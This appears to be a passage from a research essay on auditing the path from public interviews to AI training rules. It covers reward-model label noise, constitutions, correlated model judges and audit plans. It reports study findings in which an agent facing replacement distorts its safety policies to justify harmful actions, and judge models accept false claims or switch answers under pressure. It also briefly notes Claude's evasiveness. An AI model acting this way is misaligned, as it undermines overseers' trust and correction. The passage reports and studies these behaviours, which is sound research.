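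Reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested whether the reward models still rated the better response higher. On the RewardBench benchmark, they scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. With entirely random labels, the score was 0.532, close to chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its scaling trend held even when noise had changed a third of 300,000 labels, though more comparisons may be needed to average out the noise.

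According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), real errors are concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts because people disagree more about them.

When errors all lean the same way, a reward model can learn them as if they were preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument with a worked example, not an experiment. If the raters' state raises their chance of picking one kind of response from 0.50 to 0.53, the Bradley-Terry model gives that kind a reward advantage of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

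Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. Many methods maximize the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(0.12/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is 3.3, which turns even odds into 77 to 23. Training rarely reaches the optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong preference in the model.

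Some systematic errors do little harm, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted the labels systematically, and its reward models performed about as well as before, probably because a uniform shift along a rating scale mostly preserves which response people preferred. If so, a summarizer that makes everyone sound equally mild would do less harm than one that softens only objections.

Combining several people's ratings can also introduce error. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the behavior of trained models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version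 to train seven small models.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Majority voting lost about a third of the effect. Part of the pattern must come from the amount of data, since keeping only unanimously rated responses discards most of them. The amount of data explains less of the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both produce one rating per response, although three raters on a five-point scale may have no majority. The difference between keeping every rating and using the majority's was more than twice the 0.035 effect of training on women's ratings instead of men's.

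If a model learns to avoid a response that most raters thought was fine, though, it may become less toxic by this measure but reflect those raters less well.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of labels for harmful content, found that models trained on majority labels would not learn that certain groups consider some material harmful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar problem with posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. It hypothesizes that the problem extends to reward models but does not test this. It also notes that when two of three people outvote the third, the third may have misread the post.

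### Compressing choices into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct measure of how much a short list of principles loses, although it starts from people's choices instead of their words. The researchers gave a model pairs of responses and told it which one people had preferred in each. The model proposed principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. The model then applied each remaining principle to the data, and the researchers kept the ones that best predicted the choices. By default they dropped any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so a rare concern would not make the list.

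To test the list of principles, the researchers gave it to a model and asked it to predict people's choices on new pairs. GPT-4o already did this well without the list because its own preferences resemble most people's. The researchers therefore reversed all the recorded choices so that GPT-4o could no longer rely on those preferences. It matched 27% of the reversed choices without the list and 66% with it. On a larger set of pairs, it matched 34% without the list and 61% with it. Random guessing would match 50%.

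The principles therefore carried information, but they led to the wrong answer at least a third of the time. No list of principles could eliminate all of these errors, because people don't choose consistently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and matched 64.5% of people's original choices. Filtering out and rewriting weak principles raised this only to 65.5%. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) had also improved the method, but subtle differences between responses remained hard to capture.

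The method can also produce principles that nobody intended. In three of six runs on the original choices, Findeis and colleagues got a list that included a principle favoring verbose or redundant responses. But a principle favoring "overly lengthy" responses predicted only 52% of the choices it applied to. People may have picked some long responses because they were more complete, but someone who read only the list would think they wanted padding. The researchers warn that a principle can predict choices without being the reason for them. Written reasons should help with this if the summary keeps each reason with the choice it explains.

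### How vague principles leave room for a model's own reading

Suppose a drafter turns Ines's answer into "Choose the response that handles medication responsibly". The judging model might rate a response that gives an accurate dose as the most responsible, and training would then reward what she wanted to forbid. The principle isn't false, but it omits her view, so the judging model's own associations with responsibility determine which response it prefers.

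*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested how often models interpret the same rule differently. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations.

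That standard is demanding, because five judges who each gave an odd verdict 13% of the time would split on about half the cases. The researchers had also reworded the rules from comparisons ("choose the response that most supports...") into requirements. It is hard to say whether a reply about spreadsheets "clearly recognizes" a right to equality, so the new wording probably caused some of the disagreement. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally made their verdicts more consistent.

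Clifford and colleagues had models compare responses, as constitutional training does. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which response followed it better. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeated runs. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, which may average out over many comparisons. The remaining 7 or 8 points reflect differences in how models interpret the words, which would not average out if one model did all the judging.

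Longer documents have gaps too. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between values. They found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or was open to interpretation. OpenAI's models, which share one specification, often handled such cases differently from one another.

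Even a clear principle can have less effect on a model because of how it is worded. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko and Bogucka (2025) found that models trained on a constitution followed negatively worded principles well but struggled with positively worded ones. A drafter who changes Ines's "never tell anyone what dose to take" into "be careful about doses" may weaken both its meaning and its effect in training.

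### One model family at every step

A developer could easily use the same family of models to interview people, code their answers, write the rules and grade the responses. No published study appears to have followed an error through all four steps, so the danger that one would carry through is inferred.

Suppose the interviewing model takes Ines's "unless there's honestly no doctor to be had" as a figure of speech and doesn't ask what she means. The coding model also treats the phrase as a figure of speech and records only that she opposes stating doses. The rule-writing model then drafts a ban with no exceptions. When a test user who has no doctor gets a dose with a warning, the grading model marks the response as a violation. Comparing each step only with the one before it wouldn't reveal the error, because the two would agree completely.

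How well a second model can catch the first model's errors depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a model coding testimony misses 20% of the exceptions in it. If the checker independently overlooks 20% of those missed exceptions, 4% of all exceptions get past both models. If the checker is closely related to the first model and overlooks 90% of them, 18% of all exceptions get past both.

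Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models. But when *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges and did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge.

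The usual formula for n equally correlated judges shows why adding more doesn't fix this:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. When ρ is 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 2.5.

Specialized graders may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge and found that both made largely the same mistakes, possibly because all the judges read the rubrics too literally. None of these studies used testimony, so judges' errors might be less correlated for interviews, or more correlated for remarks like Ines's that every model tends to take literally.

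### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have altered a summary of testimony, trained a model on it and measured how the model's behavior changed. The nearest experiment, in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), altered a specification instead. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same preferences about cheese, one explaining them by affordability and the other by a fondness for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents discussing one of the specifications, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.

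The copies learned different values. The one with the affordability specification preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations about cheese were the same for both, so the difference in values came from the stated reasons.

A summary that separates a conclusion from its reason can change how a model behaves in other situations. Ines objects to a model giving doses because people like her sister will obey without question. A model that learned this reason might also be more careful when a trusting user asks about investments. If a summarizer left the reason out and a drafter supplied another, such as the company's legal liability, the model might learn the same rule about doses but become evasive about anything that could lead to a lawsuit.

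Li and colleagues also found that giving reasons for rules affects how well models follow them. They tested models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful. With bare rules, a Qwen2.5 model distorted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

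The researchers designed the toy cheese specifications to differ as much as possible and generated many documents about each one. One respondent's reason might get a single sentence in a long specification, so misreporting it would probably have a much smaller effect in practice.

A direct experiment could start with a few hundred interviews and a summary that the respondents had approved. Researchers would then make altered versions of the summary, each with one realistic error. One might omit a view held by 8% of respondents, another might drop the exceptions, and a third might swap the two most popular positions. The same drafter would turn every version into principles without knowing which was which, and the researchers would train several copies of a small model on each set of principles.

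The researchers would then test the models on prompts where the error should matter and others where it shouldn't. Differences between models trained on the same accurate summary would show how much variation to expect by chance. The researchers could repeat the training with increasing amounts of ordinary preference data to see how much it takes to make the error undetectable. Li and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that the training itself would be affordable.

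### Whether later steps dilute the errors

One can reasonably argue that summarization errors rarely matter much in the end, because staff read the proposed rules, the summary is a small part of what a model learns from, and users complain when a model behaves badly.

Staff review probably works well against strange rules, because a reviewer who sees "AI should prescribe in rural areas" will ask where it came from. Reviewers are less likely to notice that a good rule is missing, since an omission leaves nothing odd to see. OpenAI's internal reviewers knew the intended meaning of its Model Spec and could reject bad proposals, but the company said their feedback could not scale to the earlier stage of proposing rules.

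Other training data can outweigh a faulty rule. Suppose 10% of the comparisons about medication come from a rule that wrongly favors stating a dose 90% of the time, and the rest come from people who favor it 40% of the time. Then 45% of all the comparisons favor stating the dose, so a reward model that learned this average would still lean slightly against it. But if no other data cover people who can't reach a doctor, the faulty rule determines the model's behavior in that case. Other data therefore protect least against a faulty rule in unusual situations, which are often the ones that minority views are about.

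The harm a summarization error does also depends on the topic. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models under four constitutions on questions of medical ethics. Changing the constitution barely affected their scores for acting in the patient's interest, which were already high, but had a much larger effect on their scores for autonomy and justice. A mistaken principle probably does little harm where models already have a firm habit. Developers mostly consult the public on contested questions, where a model's habits may be weaker.

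Dilution also affects accurate summaries as much as faulty ones. If a developer's other data would outweigh a wrong sentence about doses, they would also outweigh the right one, so the testimony would make no difference either way.

Later feedback offers the best chance of correcting errors that many users notice. It is less likely to help Ines's neighbors, because few users are in their position and those who get a useless answer at night may stop asking. If the developer uses the same family of models to summarize complaints, those summaries could omit the exception again.

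## How to audit the path from testimony to target

An auditor needs the original responses and everything the developer made from them, including the themes, labels, summary, draft rules and trained model. Someone should read responses before looking at any output, because the government tests suggest that people who have seen a machine's labels tend to keep them.

### Reading a random sample first

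At least two people read randomly chosen responses and list the views they find. They then compare their list with the machine's to see which views theme generation missed.

The number of responses they need depends on how rare a view they want to find. If a share p of respondents hold a view, the chance that n random responses contain no instance of it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

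n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

Reviewers at the Department for Transport took between one and five hours per 100 responses, mostly short written answers. At that rate, the reading would take:

| Share of respondents who hold the view | Responses needed to be 95% sure of meeting it once | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 to 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 to 15 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 15 to 75 |
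| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 to 150 |

These figures are for a single view. If there are 15 views, each supported by 1% of respondents, readers need to read about 570 responses to be 95% sure of seeing them all. Readers also need more responses if they don't recognize every instance of a view. Someone who notices only four in five instances of a 1% view needs 373 responses instead of 299.

A random sample contains few people from small groups. If 5% of respondents live in remote areas, a sample of 300 includes about 15 of them, and there is a 21% chance that it misses a view held by a tenth of remote respondents. With 45 more people from remote areas, readers will probably see even a view held by 5% of the group. Analysts must then give each person in this group less weight when they estimate totals or apply the statistical correction described earlier.

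Responses to which the machine assigned no theme also deserve extra reading. Suppose 600 of 10,000 responses have no theme, and these include 12 of the 20 people who hold some rare view. The view is ten times as common there as in the full set, so readers need about 150 responses to find it instead of 1,500. Whoever draws the sample should mix these with the random responses, so that readers don't know which ones have no theme. The extra reading won't help if everyone who holds the view also mentioned something common and was assigned a theme for that.

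Comparing the two lists takes judgment. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst. A view on the readers' list may therefore fall within a broad machine theme, and the auditor has to decide whether someone who saw only that theme would learn of the view.

Software can help with long lists. In *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) merged the codes of four people and four machine coders, then measured how much of the combined list each coder covered and how many codes only that coder had found. They also tested deliberately bad coders. One had read an unrelated conversation and covered only 36% of the combined list, which revealed the problem. But another, told to write far too many codes, scored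 better on coverage, so a high score can result simply from a long list.

### Planting views at known rates

A random sample contains too few instances of any rare view to measure how often the machine finds it. An auditor can add more instances to a copy of the data and run the whole pipeline on that copy.

Suppose the readers found no one who wanted an AI to send a record of its medical advice to the family doctor. Writers add this wish, in varied words, to 100 of 10,000 interviews. If the machine labels it in 70 of them, its recall for that view is about 70%, give or take 9 points. The auditor also checks whether the wish appears in the summary and the draft rules, then repeats the test with 50 and 20 interviews to find how rare the wish can be before it is lost.

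Anthropic validated Clio with a similar test. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages from 20 known categories, such as financial planning. Clio's 94% accuracy, mentioned earlier, comes from this set. Random guessing would have scored 5%, and Clio scored above 92% in every language. It scored 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers attribute some of that drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the conversations it wrote worse.

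Clio formed small clusters of conversations without help, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories to sort them into, so the 94% figure doesn't show that it would have discovered those categories. When it had to create its own broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The 20 categories also averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test provides little evidence about rare topics.

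Synthetic conversations are probably easier to sort than real speech. Claude wrote each one to fit a single category and also summarized it, so unusual phrasing was less likely to cause errors. When the researchers checked summaries of 200 real conversations by hand, they judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the failures involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. Ines's answer contains at least four separate points, so it is more like those conversations than like the synthetic ones.

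A planted test is harder when people from different backgrounds write the passages and insert them into real interviews that are mostly about other things. Some passages should be stories or sarcastic remarks, and others should sound unsure. Even then, the test covers only views that the auditor thought of planting.

### Rerunning the analysis

Rerunning the summary with a different model, prompt or order of responses shows which results depend on those choices. Computing is a small part of the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that one Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Most of the time goes into comparing the results by hand.

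Running the same model again with the same prompt can change the themes it finds. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran three models six times each on one therapy interview. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement between runs (kappa 0.907), but each of its main themes appeared in only 50% to 83% of the runs. A developer who ran it once could easily have missed a main theme. If a theme appears in half of all runs, five runs have a 97% chance of showing it at least once.

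Changing the model can matter more than changing the prompt, as *When Models Disagree* found. It gave the comments on food shops described earlier to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their labels for support or opposition matched human labels 91% to 96% of the time, whatever the prompt. But when the models could name the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, and 78% of comments got three or four different themes.

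Some of this disagreement is harmless. For one comment, two models wrote "small business impact" and another wrote "inventory waste", and both themes describe what a shop worker said. Full agreement rose to 30% when the models were given a fixed list of 17 themes. A person should read the comments on which models still disagree, because a drafter who sees only one model's theme may not know that another reasonable reading exists.

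Reruns won't reveal errors that all the models share. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), human coders used the label "Expressing Concerns" 50 times. Claude Haiku used it 37 times, DeepSeek-Chat 35 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32. A second prompt raised the counts to 41, 43 and 37, all still below the human count. An auditor who compared only the models would have found similar counts and missed that all of them were low.

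Developers should choose the models and prompts before they see any results, then publish the results from every combination, as *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends. They also need to repeat the audit when they upgrade the model. The Department for Transport found that small changes to a prompt altered the results, and it had to rewrite and retest its prompts with each new model.

### Tracing rules back and responses forward

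The developer should keep a list of the responses behind each sentence in the summary and each draft rule. An auditor reads a random sample from each list and checks whether each person said what the sentence or rule claims, how firmly, and with what conditions. Even if all 30 responses in a sample support a rule, up to about 10% of the full list could still not support it.

Quotations need the same check even in small studies. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) drew on interviews with only five people, but using Claude to compare every quotation with the transcripts revealed several that had been attributed to the wrong person.

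Tracing backward finds claims with too little support, but it can't find a view that never reached the summary. For that, the auditor starts with a random response and looks for what became of each point in it. The result for Ines might be:

| What Ines said | Where it went | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It calmed her at night | A sentence on health advice outside clinic hours | Kept |
| It should never tell anyone a dose | A rule to "be careful about doses" | Weakened |
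| Her sister would just take it | Nowhere | Lost, no reason recorded |
| Something is better than nothing if there's no doctor | Nowhere | A drafter left it out and recorded why |
| "Wonderful, so that's my doctor now" | The count of people who trust AI advice | Reversed |

The third row is probably a mistake, while the fourth is a decision that people can argue about, but the two look identical without a record of deliberate omissions. Forward tracing takes a person several minutes per response, though it goes faster if the blind readers have already listed the points. It is the most direct way to find out how often conditions and reasons disappear.

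### Checking whether large groups have a rule

Tracing shows what happened to individual responses. An auditor may also want to know whether the finished list neglects a sizable group of people who want the same thing. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this, designed for public deliberations where hundreds of people propose questions for a panel of experts that has time for only a few.

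The test uses an idea from voting theory called justified representation. If n people share k places on a list, any group of at least n/k people with a common preference deserves one place. Each person i has a score u_i(q) for how well item q represents them, and v_i is their score for the best item already on the list. A group S has a justified complaint if it contains at least n/k people and some proposed item q satisfies

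lowest u_i(q) in S > highest v_i in S

Everyone in the group scores the missing item above the same threshold, and everything on the list at or below it.

The algorithm takes each missing item in turn, tries each person's v_i as the line, and counts the people who meet both conditions. If c is the largest count it finds, the list's value is c × k / n. Lower values are better, and a value below 1 means no group large enough to deserve a place has a complaint. Sorting the scores first makes this fast enough for large groups.

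Suppose six people share two rules, so three people deserve one. The developer has chosen the rules on honesty and privacy and left out the one on doses:

| Person | Honesty rule | Privacy rule | Dose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Person 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Person 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Person 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

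With the line at 0.6, the first four people score the dose rule above it and both chosen rules at or below it. The value is 4 × 2 / 6, or 1.33, so the list fails. Replacing the privacy rule with the dose rule lowers the value to 0, because nobody then prefers the missing rule to the better of the two on the list.

De and colleagues applied the test to 12 past sessions of online deliberations on voting reform and AI. They compared the questions that moderators had chosen with lists written by GPT-4o and with the best possible selection of participants' own questions:

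| How the list was made | Range of values | Sessions with a value above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions, average | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Human moderators | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 of 12 |
| Best selection of participants' questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 of 12 |

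In the worst session, the moderators left out a question that would have better served about 60 of the 293 participants, even though a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a question. GPT-4o's average list beat the moderators' list in 10 of the 12 sessions. But carefully selecting people's own words did at least as well as GPT-4o's best attempt in nine of the 12, which is a good reason to consider quoting respondents instead of paraphrasing them.

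The scores are the weak point. De and colleagues assumed that a question represents a participant to the extent that its embedding is close to that of the question the participant proposed. They showed that embeddings are fairly good at recognizing duplicate questions, but they couldn't ask participants whether they felt represented. The assumption could fail badly for rules, because "AI should state doses" and "AI should never state doses" contradict each other but may have similar embeddings, since they are about the same topic. An auditor should have people score a sample of the pairs, or ask respondents directly.

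The test also does not guarantee that small groups are represented. With 10,000 people and 20 rules, a group needs 500 members to be guaranteed a rule, so a view that 1% hold can be left out without affecting the test result.

### Returning the summary and draft rules to respondents

Respondents can catch misreadings that nobody else would notice, but many people approve whatever they receive. In most of the published checks, they changed little:

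- For *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) returned transcripts to 51 people in Canadian health care and found that the review added little accuracy.
- In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 participants chose to review their transcripts, and no correction affected the analysis.
- In *Giving an account of patients' experience*, patients received a one-page summary of the themes, and all of them agreed with it.
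- In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve participants discussed a 15-page report. Interviewers asked about each finding, including whether anything was overstated or missing, and still had no reason to change their interpretations.

Experiments with deliberate errors suggest that people's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it is accurate. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate moral statements on paper, then used a hidden slip to reverse two of the statements before asking people to explain their answers. People corrected only 47% of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. They noticed more often when they held strong views, but still missed 31% of reversals on statements they had rated at the extremes of the scale.

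Detection rates vary a lot with the setup. In a similar experiment during a Swedish election (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013), people detected at most 22% of altered replies. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses, the kind of choice that developers use to train reward models. The next page sometimes presented the rejected response as their choice, and they missed 91% of these swaps.

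Errors in summaries are usually subtler than a complete reversal. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote about political questions and then edited an AI version of each opinion until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own writing 63% of the time, often because they thought the AI version reflected their opinion better. Yet other people who read both thought the AI versions made the writers sound more extreme and more confident. The effect on confidence was largest for people who had sounded unsure in their own words, and this loss of hedging is what an auditor wants to catch. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

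A wrong summary may also change what people think they said. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people later recalled their answers, 68% of the altered answers they had accepted shifted toward the alteration, while 19% of the unaltered answers changed. An auditor should therefore record the original answer first and correct any deliberate error immediately.

More active checks seem to work better. Six Indigenous participants helped analyze the interviews for *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, and their work led to revised concepts. Four of the five people interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* discussed the findings with the researcher and qualified or contradicted some of them. Moral graph elicitation lets people edit the machine's version of their values.

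One good format is to show people their own words beside three short summaries, two of which contain a plausible mistake, and ask which is closest and what is wrong with it. "None of these" should be an option. Asking how sure they are may also help, because *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't notice the change.

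An auditor can also insert deliberate mistakes to estimate how many errors people overlook. Suppose 100 people receive a summary that deliberately omits an exception they stated, and 40 of them object. Another 300 people receive an unaltered summary, and 24 of them, or 8%, object. If people spot real errors as often as deliberate ones and never object to a correct summary, the true error rate is 8% / 40%, or 20%. Participants should know beforehand that some summaries contain deliberate mistakes.

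Auditors should check the draft rules separately and include enough people who opposed each rule, since a random sample may contain only a few. They should ask participants whether the summary reported their view fairly and, separately, whether they accept the rule, because someone can reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. Showing participants what the rule would do also helps. Ines might approve "be careful about doses" until she sees an AI follow it by giving her sister a dose with a warning.

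### Testing the trained model on the original cases

Even a perfect rule may not change how a model behaves, so the audit has to continue after training. Test cases should come from the interviews, because cases based on the summary would miss whatever the summary left out. Ideally, the developer also keeps several hundred interviews out of the pipeline and draws some test cases from those.

Ines's answer suggests three test cases. In the first, someone casually asks how much of a medicine to take. In the second, the user says a trusting relative will take whatever the AI recommends. In the third, a storm has cut the user off from any doctor. Ines would want the model to withhold a dose in the first two and probably to help in the third. If the model refuses all three, it may have learned a ban without her exception, and if it gives a dose in all three, it may have learned only to add a warning.

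Graders should not know which model wrote each response, and they should also grade responses from a version trained without the new rules. Without that comparison, the new model might pass because of something it had already learned. Some of the graders should be original respondents.

An average score can hide failures on unusual cases. If 5 of 1,000 test prompts concern people without a doctor, a model that fails all five loses only half a point. Similarly, Wu found that swapping 10% of the preference labels in reward models' training data lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But swapping 16% was enough to halve the average gap between the scores for better and worse responses in a small model, as was swapping 33% in a larger one. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of many responses was no better than choosing at random, though the scores it gave kept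 rising. Results should therefore be reported separately for each view.

An auditor can't tell from a failed case alone which step caused the failure, so they have to go back through the trace. A few failures may also be due to chance, so each case needs several responses.

### Using a model as the auditor

A model can check every quotation and follow every link between a rule and its responses, which would be impractical for a human team at this scale. It is less suited to judging whether a summary captures what someone meant, because it may misread the testimony in the same way the summarizer did. Zhu and colleagues trained a judge model for this kind of task, and its judgments agreed only moderately with people's.

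The wording of an auditor's question can also change a model's answer. Wu tested 15 models as judges by telling them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always detected the error, but six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the reasoning behind the original choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Under explicit pressure to change a choice, the typical model switched 91% of the time. An auditing model should therefore read the responses and record its own interpretation before it sees the summary, and the prompt shouldn't mention that anyone has approved the summary.

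People can test the auditing model by giving it summaries with known errors, including dropped exceptions and misread sarcasm. They should also check a random sample of what it approved. If it approves 950 of 1,000 sentences and people find 5 errors in a random 100 of the approved sentences, it has probably missed about 48 errors. Checking only the 50 sentences it flagged would reveal none of them.

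People may also see things that several models miss. In *When Models Disagree*, one person labeled 40 comments, then revised 21 of the labels after seeing the models' versions. Nine of the revised labels described the comment in a way that none of the models had at first. Only one person was tested, and a new label isn't necessarily a better one, but the result is a reason to keep human readers even when an audit uses several models.

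### A plan for 10,000 interviews

The hours below are rough estimates, based on 10 minutes to read and annotate each interview and 20 rules drafted by the developer. A small pilot would improve the estimates.

| Check | Amount of work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reading | 600 random interviews, 150 with no theme, and 60 more from each of three small groups, plus 15 hours to compare lists | 170 |
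| Planted views | 300 short passages covering three views, run at rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% | 40 |
| Reruns | Three models, two prompts and two orders, for 12 runs | 24 |
| Tracing | 30 responses for each rule, and 300 interviews traced forward from the readers' notes | 55 |
| Representation | The scoring program, with people checking a sample of its scores | 10 |
| Respondent checks | 400 people for 15 minutes each, including some who opposed each rule | 40 |
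| Trained model | 60 cases, five responses from each of two models, and three graders per response | 80 |
| Auditing model | 200 of its verdicts | 10 |

The total is about 430 staff hours, or roughly eleven weeks for one person, plus 100 hours of respondents' time. Reading all 10,000 interviews once would take nearly 1,700 hours and still wouldn't test the rules or the model.

Readers of the 600 random interviews have a good chance of seeing every view that at least 1% of people hold. They have only about a 70% chance of seeing a view that 0.2% hold, so a developer that worries about very rare views should read around 1,400 interviews. A team with only 100 hours should probably spend half of them on 300 blind readings and the rest on forward tracing and a small respondent check, because those checks are the most likely to find something nobody had thought to look for.

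The Department for Transport has drafted a public record for its consultation tool that covers why officials use it, who is responsible and how it works. For an alignment target, outsiders would also need to see:

- how many interviews the developer discarded before the analysis, and why
- the blind readers' list of views beside the machine's
- every model, prompt and date, with the results of all the runs
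- the share of planted views that survived each step
- the number of responses behind each rule, and the views that staff deliberately left out, with their reasons
- how many respondents the auditors contacted, how many replied, how many objected, and how many noticed the deliberate mistakes
- the trained model's results for each view, beside those of the version without the new rules
- the errors that the developer corrected, and any that it decided to leave

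If the transcripts have to stay private, an outside auditor should have access to them, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose which ones the auditor reads.
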